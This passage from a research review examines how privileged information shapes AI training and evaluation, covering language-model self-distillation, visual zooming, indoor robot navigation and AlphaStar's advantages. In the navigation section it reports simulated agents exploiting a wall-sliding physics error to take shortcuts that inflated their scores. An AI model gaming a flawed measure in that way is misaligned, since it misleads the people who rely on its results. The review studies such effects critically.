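| π-Distill, across values of α | 40.7–44.1 | 29.7–31.1 | 7.3–12.0 |
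| DeepSeek V3.1 itself | 45.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |

The student was tested without hints on tasks that had not appeared in training, so these are gains in usable skill. π-Distill also did better than a method that had access to DeepSeek's reasoning. The airline results are weak evidence, because that test has only 50 tasks and repeated runs differed widely.

This probably succeeded partly because DeepSeek had no privileged information when it produced the runs. It had to look things up, for example by using an email address to find a customer's account. A teacher that follows its actions therefore shows how to gather information, which the teacher in the two-door game never does.

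In travel planning, some forms of extra information lowered Qwen3-8B's score before training, and the teacher had to learn to use them. With π-Distill, information that made the teacher act very differently from the student tended to produce worse students. Setting α to 0.5, which trained the teacher and student equally, was the most reliable choice.

### How much the solution contributes

When a student improves under a teacher that has seen the solution, the improvement may not come from the solution. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher is also in thinking mode while the student answers directly, so the teacher would score tokens differently even without the solution. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* by also training students with a teacher that had not seen the solution.

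They prepared 5,319 problems with six references each, from the bare answer to a complete record of the reasoning. All six ended with the same answer. The students trained on 1,536 of the problems and took a test of 384 others. Qwen3-1.7B, which scored about 80% in thinking mode before training, gained as follows:

| Reference given to the teacher | Average length (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
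| None | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Ordered steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 |
| Complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Training without a reference produces more than half of the largest gain. Using a wrong answer as the reference gives nearly the same gain as using none, and the complete reasoning does no better than the bare answer. The polished solution scores 1.30 points higher than no reference, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.41. But comparing six references raises the chance that one looks good by luck, and after a standard correction for this, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

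The content of a reference can still matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced either the polished solution or the ordered steps with text of the same length from another problem, accuracy fell by about two points. Each comparison used only one training run.

Adhinarta and colleagues varied the teacher's thinking mode as well as its reference. They tested the resulting Qwen3-8B students in direct-answer mode on the three mathematics competitions. The untrained model scored 19.3%.

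| Teacher's mode | Correct solution | No solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.2% |
| Direct answer | 19.5% | 20.4% | 19.1% |

The improvement came from the teacher's thinking mode, and showing the teacher the correct solution reduced it. The students had learned to think at length in a mode meant for direct answers. Their answers became about three to six times as long, and up to 69.9% contained a stray marker that normally ends a passage of thinking. Ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning raised the direct-answer score to 50.0%, more than any of these teachers did. When the students were also in thinking mode, every version gained only one to two points.

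Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their largest gains came on problems that the untrained model had failed in all four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. The student therefore probably got better at using an ability it already had. Since both modes use the same weights, practice in one can also improve the other.

The solution does help the teacher. Hossain and colleagues cut Qwen3-1.7B's attempts short at various points and let the model continue with or without the solution. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the correct answer in 77% of continuations with the solution, 37% without it, and 32% with an unrelated solution. When the original attempt had succeeded, the rates were 99% with the solution and 95% without it. The solution therefore helps mainly where the student is going wrong, which is also where the student is least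 able to reproduce the teacher's choices.

Hossain and colleagues therefore trained only on attempts that reached the correct answer. They gave the teacher another of the student's attempts, usually one not confirmed as correct, instead of a written solution. Their method, OASIS, gained 3.2 to 3.8 points on the competitions across three model sizes, while OPSD gained 3.05 points at 1.7B, 1.98 at 4B and 0.14 at 8B. OASIS still uses privileged information, because the program that selects the attempts needs the final answers, but the teacher doesn't receive them.

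### Why the scores need care

The studies disagree on how much OPSD improves Qwen3-8B. Hossain and colleagues report a gain of 0.14 points, Adhinarta and colleagues up to 2.2, and Zhao and colleagues 3.0. Differences this small are hard to measure reliably on these tests. As Robert and Qader point out, an AIME competition has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds over three points. Changing only the random seed can shift a model's score by as much as 15 points. The studies average several answers to each question, which reduces this noise but does not make up for having so few questions.

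Choosing when to stop training also affects the results. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, applying the loss to more of each attempt seemed to add four points, but most of the gain disappeared when they compared versions after the same number of training steps.

The more serious problem may be that the results depend on the model family. Most of the evidence here comes from Qwen models, and Robert and Qader cite work in which even random training signals raised the scores of Qwen models but not those of Llama or OLMo. Some models have also memorised parts of AIME 2024. All the students have at most 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models.

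The evidence that privileged information helps is somewhat better for SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. After 50 training steps, the student whose teacher saw the complete reasoning scored 2.0 points higher than the student whose teacher saw no reference, but it scored 10.6 points lower when the students answered directly. By step 100, every version had fallen below the untrained model, although the one with the complete reasoning had fallen least.

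The kind of attempt the student trains on can reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues kept the same problems, references and test but had students train on long attempts in thinking mode instead of short direct ones. After 50 steps, students in both model families had got worse instead of better. The switch also changed how much of each attempt the training loss covered, since it applied only to the first 1,024 tokens. Extending the loss over more of the attempt did not clearly help.

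### Lost doubt and checking

Such losses may occur because students copy the confidence of a teacher that has the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, first examined how seeing a solution changes a model's writing. On 100 difficult problems, a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family averaged 13,054 tokens per response and was right 30% of the time. With a full solution in its prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and was right 98% of the time. Its use of ten words associated with doubt or checking, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check", fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8.

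The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of the model on 800 correct responses each. One set contained responses of about 12,000 tokens that the model had written without help. The other contained responses of about 2,000 tokens that it had written with the solution in view. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not on-policy distillation. The copies scored as follows on four mathematics tests:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
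|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on unaided responses | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuned on solution-guided responses | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The drops after training on solution-guided responses are far too large to be noise. Every response in that set was correct, but having the solution in view had made them easy to write. The student, which did not have the solution, learned to write short, confident arguments and lost much of the exploration it needed to find an answer. The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from losing expressions of doubt, because the guided responses were also about a sixth as long and left out other working.

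On-policy training with SDPO caused similar damage. The DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40% when the teacher had the full solution, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the solution's final write-up, without the reasoning. Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's made the drop larger, because each became more confident in response to the other.

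To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and penalised it for using the ten words. Its answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. Suppressing these words can therefore reduce accuracy, but their loss may not explain all of the drop under SDPO.

Zhang and colleagues later tried removing some of this pressure from Qwen3-1.7B by ignoring or reducing the loss wherever the student had written a word that signals reconsideration. The frequency of these words changed by about 1% at most, and accuracy did not improve. They also found that the teacher discouraged such words in both short and long attempts, although training on short attempts helped and training on long ones hurt. Pressure on these words alone therefore cannot explain the difference. But the test did not refute Kim and colleagues' explanation, because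 it removed a penalty without encouraging the student to reconsider, and it used the short, direct attempts where training had helped.

The effect also depends on how varied the problems are. Kim and colleagues note that SDPO's chemistry data contains only six main types of question, so a model can do well by confidently following a routine. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, shorter answers began to lower even the training score. On new mathematics tests, models trained with SDPO stayed below the original Qwen3-8B, even with the full set of about 14,000 problems.

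A student can also copy its teacher's references to information that only the teacher has. In an example from Wenhao Zhang's *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026), a trained student appeals to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. Zhang's remedy builds the training target mainly from a teacher that has only the first half of the solution, then adds a limited part of the change produced by seeing the rest. Students trained this way scored 2.3 points higher on average than those trained to imitate the fully informed teacher, and such shortcuts fell by 21.7%.

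### Teaching a vision model where to look

A similar problem occurs when a language model answers questions about small details in a large image. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers that receive an enlarged crop of the relevant region, while the student receives the whole image. In the training examples, that region typically makes up 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Before training, the model answers 50.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly when given the whole image and 77.2% when given the crop instead.

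The teacher already has the crop, so it answers immediately and never shows the student how to find the region. Dai and colleagues tested four published 4-billion-parameter models trained by such teachers. The untrained model answered "yes" to 35.1% of false claims about images, and the students' rates were 14 to 28 percentage points higher. The untrained model used its zoom tool on every question, while the students used it on 7% to 59% of questions.

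Images have an advantage over worked solutions here, because the crop is part of the student's own image. One well-placed zoom gives the student the teacher's view. Dai and colleagues' method, LEAP, therefore trains three decisions separately:

- **When to look.** The student tries to answer each training question several times without zooming. Training makes it more likely to zoom on questions where these attempts often fail.
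- **Where to look.** The student chooses a rectangle, and the reward depends on how well it matches the one used to make the teacher's crop.
- **What to answer.** The student imitates a target that amplifies the difference between the teacher's predictions with the crop and with a blank image.

The reward for choosing a region is

R = IoU − η(n − 1)

IoU is the area shared by the two rectangles divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The second term is a small penalty for each tool call after the first, where n is the number of calls. The correct rectangle is privileged information used only in the reward and the training images. During the test, the student has to choose its own region.

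The student learned much less about where to look when it was rewarded for correct answers than when it was trained with LEAP. Among the correct answers it gave after zooming, the zoom had missed the relevant region in 54.4% of cases with that reward, compared with 18.3% under LEAP. The student could still see the whole image, so it could often answer correctly without a useful zoom.

On six tests of fine visual detail, LEAP's 4B student averaged 82.2%, compared with 76.8% for Vision-OPD, which imitates the crop teacher directly. But LEAP also zooms during the test, and much of its lead does not come from learning to look. With the same zooming procedure, the untrained model scored 75.4%, and a student trained only on what to answer scored 81.9%. Training the student on the other two decisions as well added 0.4 points on average.

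The benefit was larger on ZoomBench, a test of very small details, where training all three decisions raised the score from 66.3% to 69.6%. The same student scored 69.5% when given the correct crop, so its own choice of region worked about as well as the privileged one. Random crops lowered the score by about eight points.

LEAP also restored zooming to 87% of questions when the student used its ordinary tool, but zooming raised the student's accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model. The student still accepted false claims 10.2 points more often than the untrained model, although less often than the four earlier students.

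## Indoor navigation: success with a perfect position sensor and without it

In the last three cases, the students were tested without the privileged information. In indoor navigation, the best-known early scores came from agents that still had it during testing. A simulated sensor gave them their exact position and heading at every step. Real robots do not have this information indoors, where GPS is imprecise. Researchers later removed the sensor, so scores now exist for both conditions.

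### The PointGoal task

In PointGoal navigation, a simulated robot starts at a random place in a building it has never visited and must reach a point given in coordinates, such as "5 metres north and 3 metres west of the start". It has a camera, usually one that also measures depth, but no map. Researchers often run the task in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real homes and offices. In the 2019 version, the robot could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it chose to stop within 0.2 metres of the target.

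A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also rewards short routes:

SPL = S × l / max(l, p)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the robot's own route. A robot that travels 12 metres to a target when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.83. The reported SPL is the average over all runs.

The position sensor, known as GPS+Compass, lets the robot recalculate the target's direction and distance after every move, so it can determine which way to head and when it has arrived. Without the sensor, the robot has to keep track of its own movement, and small errors add up. A 3-degree error in its estimated heading would make it miss a target 10 metres straight ahead by about half a metre, more than twice the distance the 2019 rules allowed.

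### Near-perfect scores with the sensor

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained agents for this task on far more experience than anyone had before. Their method spreads reinforcement learning over many processors, which each run their own simulated buildings and then combine their updates to the policy. With 64 graphics processors, an agent practised for 2.5 billion steps in under three days, which would take a person 80 years at one step per second.

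The best success rates were 99.9% on validation buildings and 99.6% on the test set. The agent with the most efficient routes had an SPL of 0.97 in validation and 0.95 on the test set, so it hardly ever took a wrong turn.

These agents did more than follow the sensor. An agent with the sensor but no camera managed short trips, which mostly require turning towards the target and walking straight. On trips of 20 to 25 metres, its SPL was only 0.3, compared with 0.95 for an agent with a camera. The agents with cameras had therefore learned to find their way around walls in unfamiliar buildings. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that they may have done so by learning how homes and offices are usually laid out.

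The paper describes the task as essentially solved for agents with the sensor. An agent without the sensor, using only a colour camera, had an SPL of 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

### The challenge of 2020

The organisers of an annual competition in the simulator changed its rules to make the scores more relevant to real robots. According to AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), they removed the position sensor and added noise to the camera and the robot's movements, basing the movement noise on measurements of LoCoBot, a small research robot. They also made the simulated robot wider, stopped it from sliding along walls, and allowed it to stop up to 0.36 metres from the goal.

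Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* that the kind of agent that had succeeded in 99.6% of runs succeeded in 0.3% under these rules. The competition winner reached 28%. The organisers had changed a lot at once, so these results alone do not show how much of the drop came from the missing sensor.

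### Separating the sensor from the noise

Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, varied the sensor and the movement noise separately. They trained agents for each combination and tested them on validation buildings, with a stopping distance of 0.2 metres:

| Position information | Exact movement | Noisy movement |
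|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| None | 9.9% | 2.8% |

Removing the sensor lowered success by 85 points even when every movement was exact. With the sensor on, adding noise to the movements lowered success by only 2 points, because the sensor gave the robot its actual position after each imprecise move.

Noisy movement lowers a robot's success rate much more when the robot must estimate its own position than when it has a perfect sensor. Datta and colleagues built an agent that estimated its position from successive depth images. It succeeded in 53.5% of runs with exact movement but in only 6.0% with noise, even after retraining. Because the effect of noise depends on whether the sensor is available, the total drop cannot be split into fixed shares for noise and for the missing sensor.

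The success rates also understate what the agents without the sensor could do. These agents could still get around obstacles and approach the target, but they often stopped in the wrong place. With exact movement, they stopped an average of 1.6 metres from the target, compared with 0.4 metres for agents with the sensor. A variant of SPL that gives credit for partial progress was 0.73 without the sensor and 0.87 with it.

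Removing the sensor changed which type of system succeeded most often. In earlier comparisons, where every agent had the sensor, learned agents with enough training outperformed conventional programs that build a map and plan a route. Without the sensor, a conventional program succeeded in 70.8% of runs with exact movement and 70.0% with noise, far more than any learned agent in the experiment. But it took long detours, and its SPL with noise was only 0.27.

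### Estimating movement from images

*Visual odometry* means estimating movement by comparing successive camera images. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to take two images and estimate how far the robot had moved and turned between them. The robot then updates its estimate of where the target is:

v̂ₜ₊₁ = Ĥₜ v̂ₜ

v̂ₜ is the target's estimated position relative to the robot at step t, and Ĥₜ is the change in viewpoint that the network infers from the images. Each position estimate builds on the last, so an error at one step carries into all later ones.

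The network learned to estimate movement from a million pairs of images, each labeled with the true movement recorded by the simulator. The navigation policy had the perfect sensor only during training. In the test, the network's estimates replaced the sensor, much as the adaptation module replaced the walking robot's privileged inputs.

With a basic version of the network, the policy succeeded in 61% of runs in validation buildings. Several changes raised this to 81%. One was to randomly switch off parts of the network during training, which made its estimates less sensitive to noise. Another was to use separate networks for moving forward, turning left and turning right. With a perfect sensor and the same noise, the policy succeeded in 97% of runs.

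Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, first confirmed that the main difficulty was knowing the robot's position. With a perfect position sensor, their policy succeeded in 99.8% of validation runs despite noisy movement and a noisy camera. They then raised success without the sensor from 64% to 96% by improving the motion estimates, mainly with ten times as many training pairs and a larger network. They also gave the network the robot's latest action as an input, and averaged its estimates over mirrored and reversed versions of each pair.

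The test results show how quickly the task became easier without the sensor:

| Agent | Position sensor | Noise | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues, 2019 rules | Perfect | None | 99.6% |
| The same kind of agent, 2020 rules | None | Camera and movement | 0.3% |
| Competition winner, 2020 | None | Camera and movement | 28% |
| Best earlier result cited by Zhao and colleagues | None | Camera and movement | 64.5% |
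| Zhao and colleagues, 2020 benchmark | None | Camera and movement | 71.7% |
| Partsey and colleagues, 2021 benchmark | None | Camera and movement | 94% |

On the 2021 benchmark, an entry by Zhao and colleagues scored 78%, so the like-for-like improvement in the last step was 16 points.

The distortion from the sensor, as defined earlier, shrank from about 85 points in Datta and colleagues' experiment with exact movement to 16 in Zhao and colleagues' validation runs and 4 in Partsey and colleagues'. The first study used a stricter stopping distance, but that cannot explain most of the change. The near-perfect score of 2019 greatly overstated what an agent could then do without the sensor, but the drop to 0.3% was not a lasting limit. Much of the navigation skill was already present in policies trained with the sensor, since both later teams kept such a policy and mainly replaced its source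 of position.

However, when Partsey and colleagues moved their agent from Gibson, the collection of building scans it had trained on, to another called Matterport3D, success fell to 94.4% with the sensor and 79.4% without it. The gap was back to 15 points because the motion estimates transferred less well than the policy. The researchers also expected to have to retrain the motion network for each new type of robot.

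A later system, *LoGoPlanner* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), reduces that dependence on one robot. It uses a single network to estimate its position, reconstruct its surroundings and plan a path, trained on simulated robots with different heights and camera angles. In simulation, it did 27.3% better, in relative terms, than earlier planners that received their exact position. The planners also differ in other ways, so this does not show that exact position is no longer useful.

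### The same agents in a simulator and a real room

Success in simulation without the sensor does not guarantee success on a physical robot. Partsey and colleagues tried their agent on a physical LoCoBot without further training. It got 92% of the way to the target on average but succeeded in only one of nine runs, again mainly because it did not stop close enough. Nine runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the true success rate is very unlikely to be near the simulated 94%.

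In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues had already studied whether simulated scores predict real ones. They put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room, scanned it in three arrangements and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Nine agents then attempted the same 15 trips three times each in the simulator and three times each on a LoCoBot robot, 810 runs in total. The robot runs took about 40 hours.

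The robot carried a laser scanner that located it to within about 7 centimetres on average, whereas estimates from its wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40. The scanner gave it nearly the same position information as the simulated agents had, so any difference between the real and simulated results came mainly from errors in the simulator rather than from the lack of a position sensor.

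The researchers measured agreement with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here sᵢ is agent i's score in the simulator, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the agents. A value near 1 means that robot scores rise with simulated scores in nearly a straight line. A value near 0 means that the simulated score is little help in choosing an agent. The SRCC does not measure whether the two scores are equal, so it would still be 1 if every agent scored exactly 30 points lower on the robot.

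With settings close to those of the 2019 competition, the SRCC was 0.60 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. Nine of the 36 pairs of agents swapped places when ranked by real instead of simulated SPL.

One reason was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along it, and agents learned to use this to take shortcuts. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall, so the recorded route could be shorter than any the robot could physically take. The physical robot stopped when it touched something, so an agent that hit walls with little penalty in the simulator could get stuck doing the same thing in the real room.

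The researchers tested the same agents in the simulator with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of movement noise. The simulator's results matched the robot's best with sliding off and no noise. The SRCC rose to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and the number of swapped pairs fell from nine to five. For example, one agent with a colour camera had an SPL of 0.44 on the robot, compared with 0.69 in simulation with sliding and 0.42 without.

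This is strong evidence that sliding inflated the scores, but the new correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents and the same room. The correlations are also uncertain because there were only nine agents. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97.

Adding noise measured on a real robot does not always make a simulator better at predicting real results. Kadian and colleagues took their noise model from measurements of a LoCoBot, but the simulator predicted the robot's results best with that noise turned off. They suspect that the model did not match conditions in their room. The 2020 competition still added movement noise measured by the same team, so its harder conditions were not necessarily more realistic in every respect.

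Sliding along walls is an error in the simulated physics, like the sloping stairs in the walking-robot simulator. It gives the agent no extra information, so removing the position sensor would not have exposed it.

### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

Later work supports matching the simulator to the particular test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared results on four tasks for robot arms and fingers. The SRCC between a standard simulated benchmark and the real robots was −0.475, so higher simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. In simulations that copied the real set-up more closely, the SRCC was 0.895.

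Making such copies has become much easier. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) scanned university rooms with an iPhone in 20 to 30 minutes each and turned the recordings into simulated rooms in another hour or two. The robot had to find the place shown in a photograph. Correlations between simulated and real success were 0.87 to 0.97. Extra training in the scanned rooms raised the physical robot's success by 20 points over a policy trained on scans of other buildings. Training a policy in the room where it will work is reasonable preparation for that room, but its success there is no evidence of how it would perform in a new one.

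Success rates in simulation and on real robots can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which tested robot arms, every policy did 9 to 31 points better in simulation than on the real robot, although the policies mostly compared the same way in both. One policy put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place.

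Simulated success can be lower than real success, so the paper's suggestion to treat it as an upper limit does not hold for every simulator. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes in every real attempt but in only 34% of simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real success for that task was 0.88, but this is weak evidence because it came from only three policies. *GASE* (2026) reports a navigation test in which simulated success was lower than real success because the simulator treated collisions too strictly, the opposite of the sliding error.

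Some researchers now replace the physics engine with a neural network that generates video of what would happen when a robot acts. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies this way, with a language model as the judge, and got nearly the same ranking as a leaderboard based on real robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, gives the correlation as 0.989. It also describes a video simulator for Google's Gemini Robotics policies that had a correlation of 0.86 but underestimated how often the robots succeeded.

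Simulated scores are thus more reliable for comparing policies than for predicting how often one will succeed. They can also help developers decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), success at packing toys peaked after 5,000 training steps and then fell, both in simulation and on the robot. The simulated and real success rates did not always match, partly because the researchers ran only 16 to 27 trials for each version of a policy.

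Developers still need some physical trials to estimate the real success rate itself. SureSim, a method described in the 2026 review, runs a few trials both in simulation and on the robot, then uses the relationship between them to interpret a much larger number of simulated runs. The additional runs make the estimate more precise if the paired results agree well, but when the correlation was low, they gave no more precision than the physical trials alone.

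## StarCraft II: an agent that saw the whole map against professional players

In the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar received information that its human opponents could also get, but only by spending time and actions looking for it. That makes its advantage harder to measure than that of a robot given a perfect position sensor, which provides information no real robot has indoors. People disagree about whether AlphaStar's advantage was unfair.

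In the usual form of StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Both players act at the same time, and professionals make more than 300 actions a minute, according to Scientific American.

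### Fog and camera

The *fog of war* hides enemy units unless one of the player's own units or buildings is close enough to see them, so players have to send out scouts. The *camera* limits how much of the remaining information a person can take in at once, because the screen shows only one part of the map in detail, beside a small overview of the whole map. The player moves the camera to look elsewhere.

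The version of AlphaStar that first beat professionals had no camera. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that it received a list of units and their properties directly from the game, covering its own units and every visible enemy unit anywhere on the map.

AlphaStar viewed the whole map at once but could not see through the fog. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, stressed that the agent had no "maphack", a cheat that reveals hidden areas, and compared its view to zooming out as far as possible. GamesBeat also reported that it could see only the parts of the map where it had units. AlphaStar therefore could not see an army that MaNa, one of its opponents, hid in the fog.

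The wide view was still privileged information if the claim is that AlphaStar plays better than professionals under the conditions in which professionals play.

### Ten wins and a loss

In December 2018, AlphaStar won all five of its games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and, a week later, all five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. Protoss was MaNa's usual race, and DeepMind ranked him among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played Zerg.

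DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, and MaNa played one more game live that day against a new version of AlphaStar. This version had to move a camera, received only on-screen information and could act only within the camera's view. MaNa won by repeatedly raiding the agent's base from a flying transport, while the agent marched its army back and forth in response. A reader of the community report objected to the "10-1" in its headline, because the agents with the wide view had won 10–0 and the agent with the camera had lost 0–1.

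DeepMind thought the camera had cost little. It had trained two new agents, one with each view, and estimated that both exceeded 7,000 points on Blizzard's match-making rating (MMR), with the camera version "almost as strong". Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give an approximate formula for what such ratings mean:

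P(A beats B) ≈ Φ((r_A − r_B) / 568)

r_A and r_B are the two ratings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player rated 100 points higher should win about 57% of games. However, DeepMind's estimates came from an internal leaderboard, and a rating earned against other agents may not reflect weaknesses that only a person would think to exploit.

The live game is weak evidence that the camera mattered. MaNa won one of his six games. If the camera made no difference and he was equally likely to win any of them, there was a one-in-six chance that his only win would be the camera game. The agents' ten earlier wins are also limited evidence, because a different agent played each game. Five wins out of five against MaNa are compatible with a true win rate as low as 48%.

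Besides having a different view, the new version had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, as Korzekwa (2019) points out in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts. In DeepMind's data, agents with about that much training lost 94% of their games against the December agents. MaNa had also had five games to learn how AlphaStar played, and the earlier agents may have had the same weakness.

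Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training both contributed. The camera version seemed to split its forces less readily and to be worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. One would expect this of an agent that has to remember what is happening off-screen.

### Separating view from speed and precision

DeepMind concluded from its two ratings that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or the wide view. But comparing the ratings tested only the effect of the view, so it could not rule out speed. As evidence on speed, DeepMind cited AlphaStar's average of about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and its average reaction time of 350 milliseconds.

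Korzekwa looked at when the actions happened. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's highest rate over five seconds was 495 actions per minute, and MaNa's was 615. But MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, while choosing targets, moving individual units and using their special abilities.

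Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals. Their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above about 450 after discounting redundant clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. AlphaStar's lowest combat peak in any game against MaNa was close to 500. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the result. He had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a battle, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

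DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed, but the limit still allowed such bursts. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said after the matches that the agent could take at most 600 actions per minute over any five seconds. That is 50 actions in five seconds, and the agent could take most of them in one second without exceeding that limit. Its average stayed low because it did little in quiet periods.

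AlphaStar also controlled units more precisely than a person can, because it selected a unit directly and gave coordinates, while a person has to find the unit in a crowd and click on it. MaNa said afterwards that AlphaStar had won every fight between armies of about the same size, and that he thought it won the games because of its unit control. In one game, its large group of Stalkers beat an army built around Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers, by attacking from several sides at once.

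That attack also depended on the wide view. AlphaStar could direct fights in different places without using actions to move a camera, so the view made its speed more useful. DeepMind replied that the agent shifted its attention between places about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did, but the professionals had to move the camera to do so. Because the value of AlphaStar's speed depended partly on the view, its total advantage cannot be split into a fixed share for each. The same was true of the position sensor and the noisy movements in indoor navigation.

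Critics disagreed about why the agent was so fast. Boing Boing summarised an argument by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who suspected that AlphaStar had learned redundant clicking from recordings of human games, and that DeepMind therefore had to set a generous limit on its actions to leave room for useful ones. This is a guess about DeepMind's reasons, and the evidence of fast play in combat does not depend on it.

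In a reply to Korzekwa's article, a former semi-professional player argued that professionals can already click fast enough, as their bursts of redundant clicks show, but that working out what to do slows them down in battle. On this view, an agent with human physical limits would still make many of the same "inhuman" moves because it can decide on them sooner. Another reader answered that recognising a threat, choosing a response and clicking cannot be measured separately in a person, so nobody can say exactly which speed limit would match human physical ability. If both are right, a limit on actions also partly restricts the agent's decision-making.

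### The version published in October 2019

For the version described in their *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues reduced both advantages. The three versions compare as follows:

| Version | Enemy units in its input | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Full details of all visible units | TLO and MaNa | Won 10 of 10 |
| January 2019 | On-screen information only | MaNa | Lost 1 of 1 |
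| October 2019 | Full details on screen; owner, type and position of visible units elsewhere | Ranked players online | Won 61 of 90 |

The October agent could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, less than half the earlier limit. DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that one such action could combine choosing units, an ability and a target, which the game's own counter may record as three actions. Each camera move counted as one of the 22. The agent also took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act on it. It chose in advance when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to unexpected events.

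Vinyals and colleagues worked out these conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees. They say that no universally accepted standard of fairness exists for such matches. TLO, who had lost to the earlier version, approved the new limits. He wrote that AlphaStar no longer always caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. His opinion is well informed, but it is not an independent check because he was on the team and is an author of the paper.

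The agent played anonymously on Blizzard's European server against players who had agreed to take part in the experiment. Its final ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings placed it in Grandmaster, a league for the top 200 players in each region, and above 99.8% of the server's roughly 90,000 ranked players.

AlphaStar was still not clearly better than a professional. Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO from his 200 most recent games. By their formula, he would beat the Protoss agent about 54% of the time and the Zerg agent about 81% of the time. The new limits may not explain the whole decline from the 5–0 win in December, because TLO was not playing his usual race then, and the October agents had to deal with all three races and several maps.

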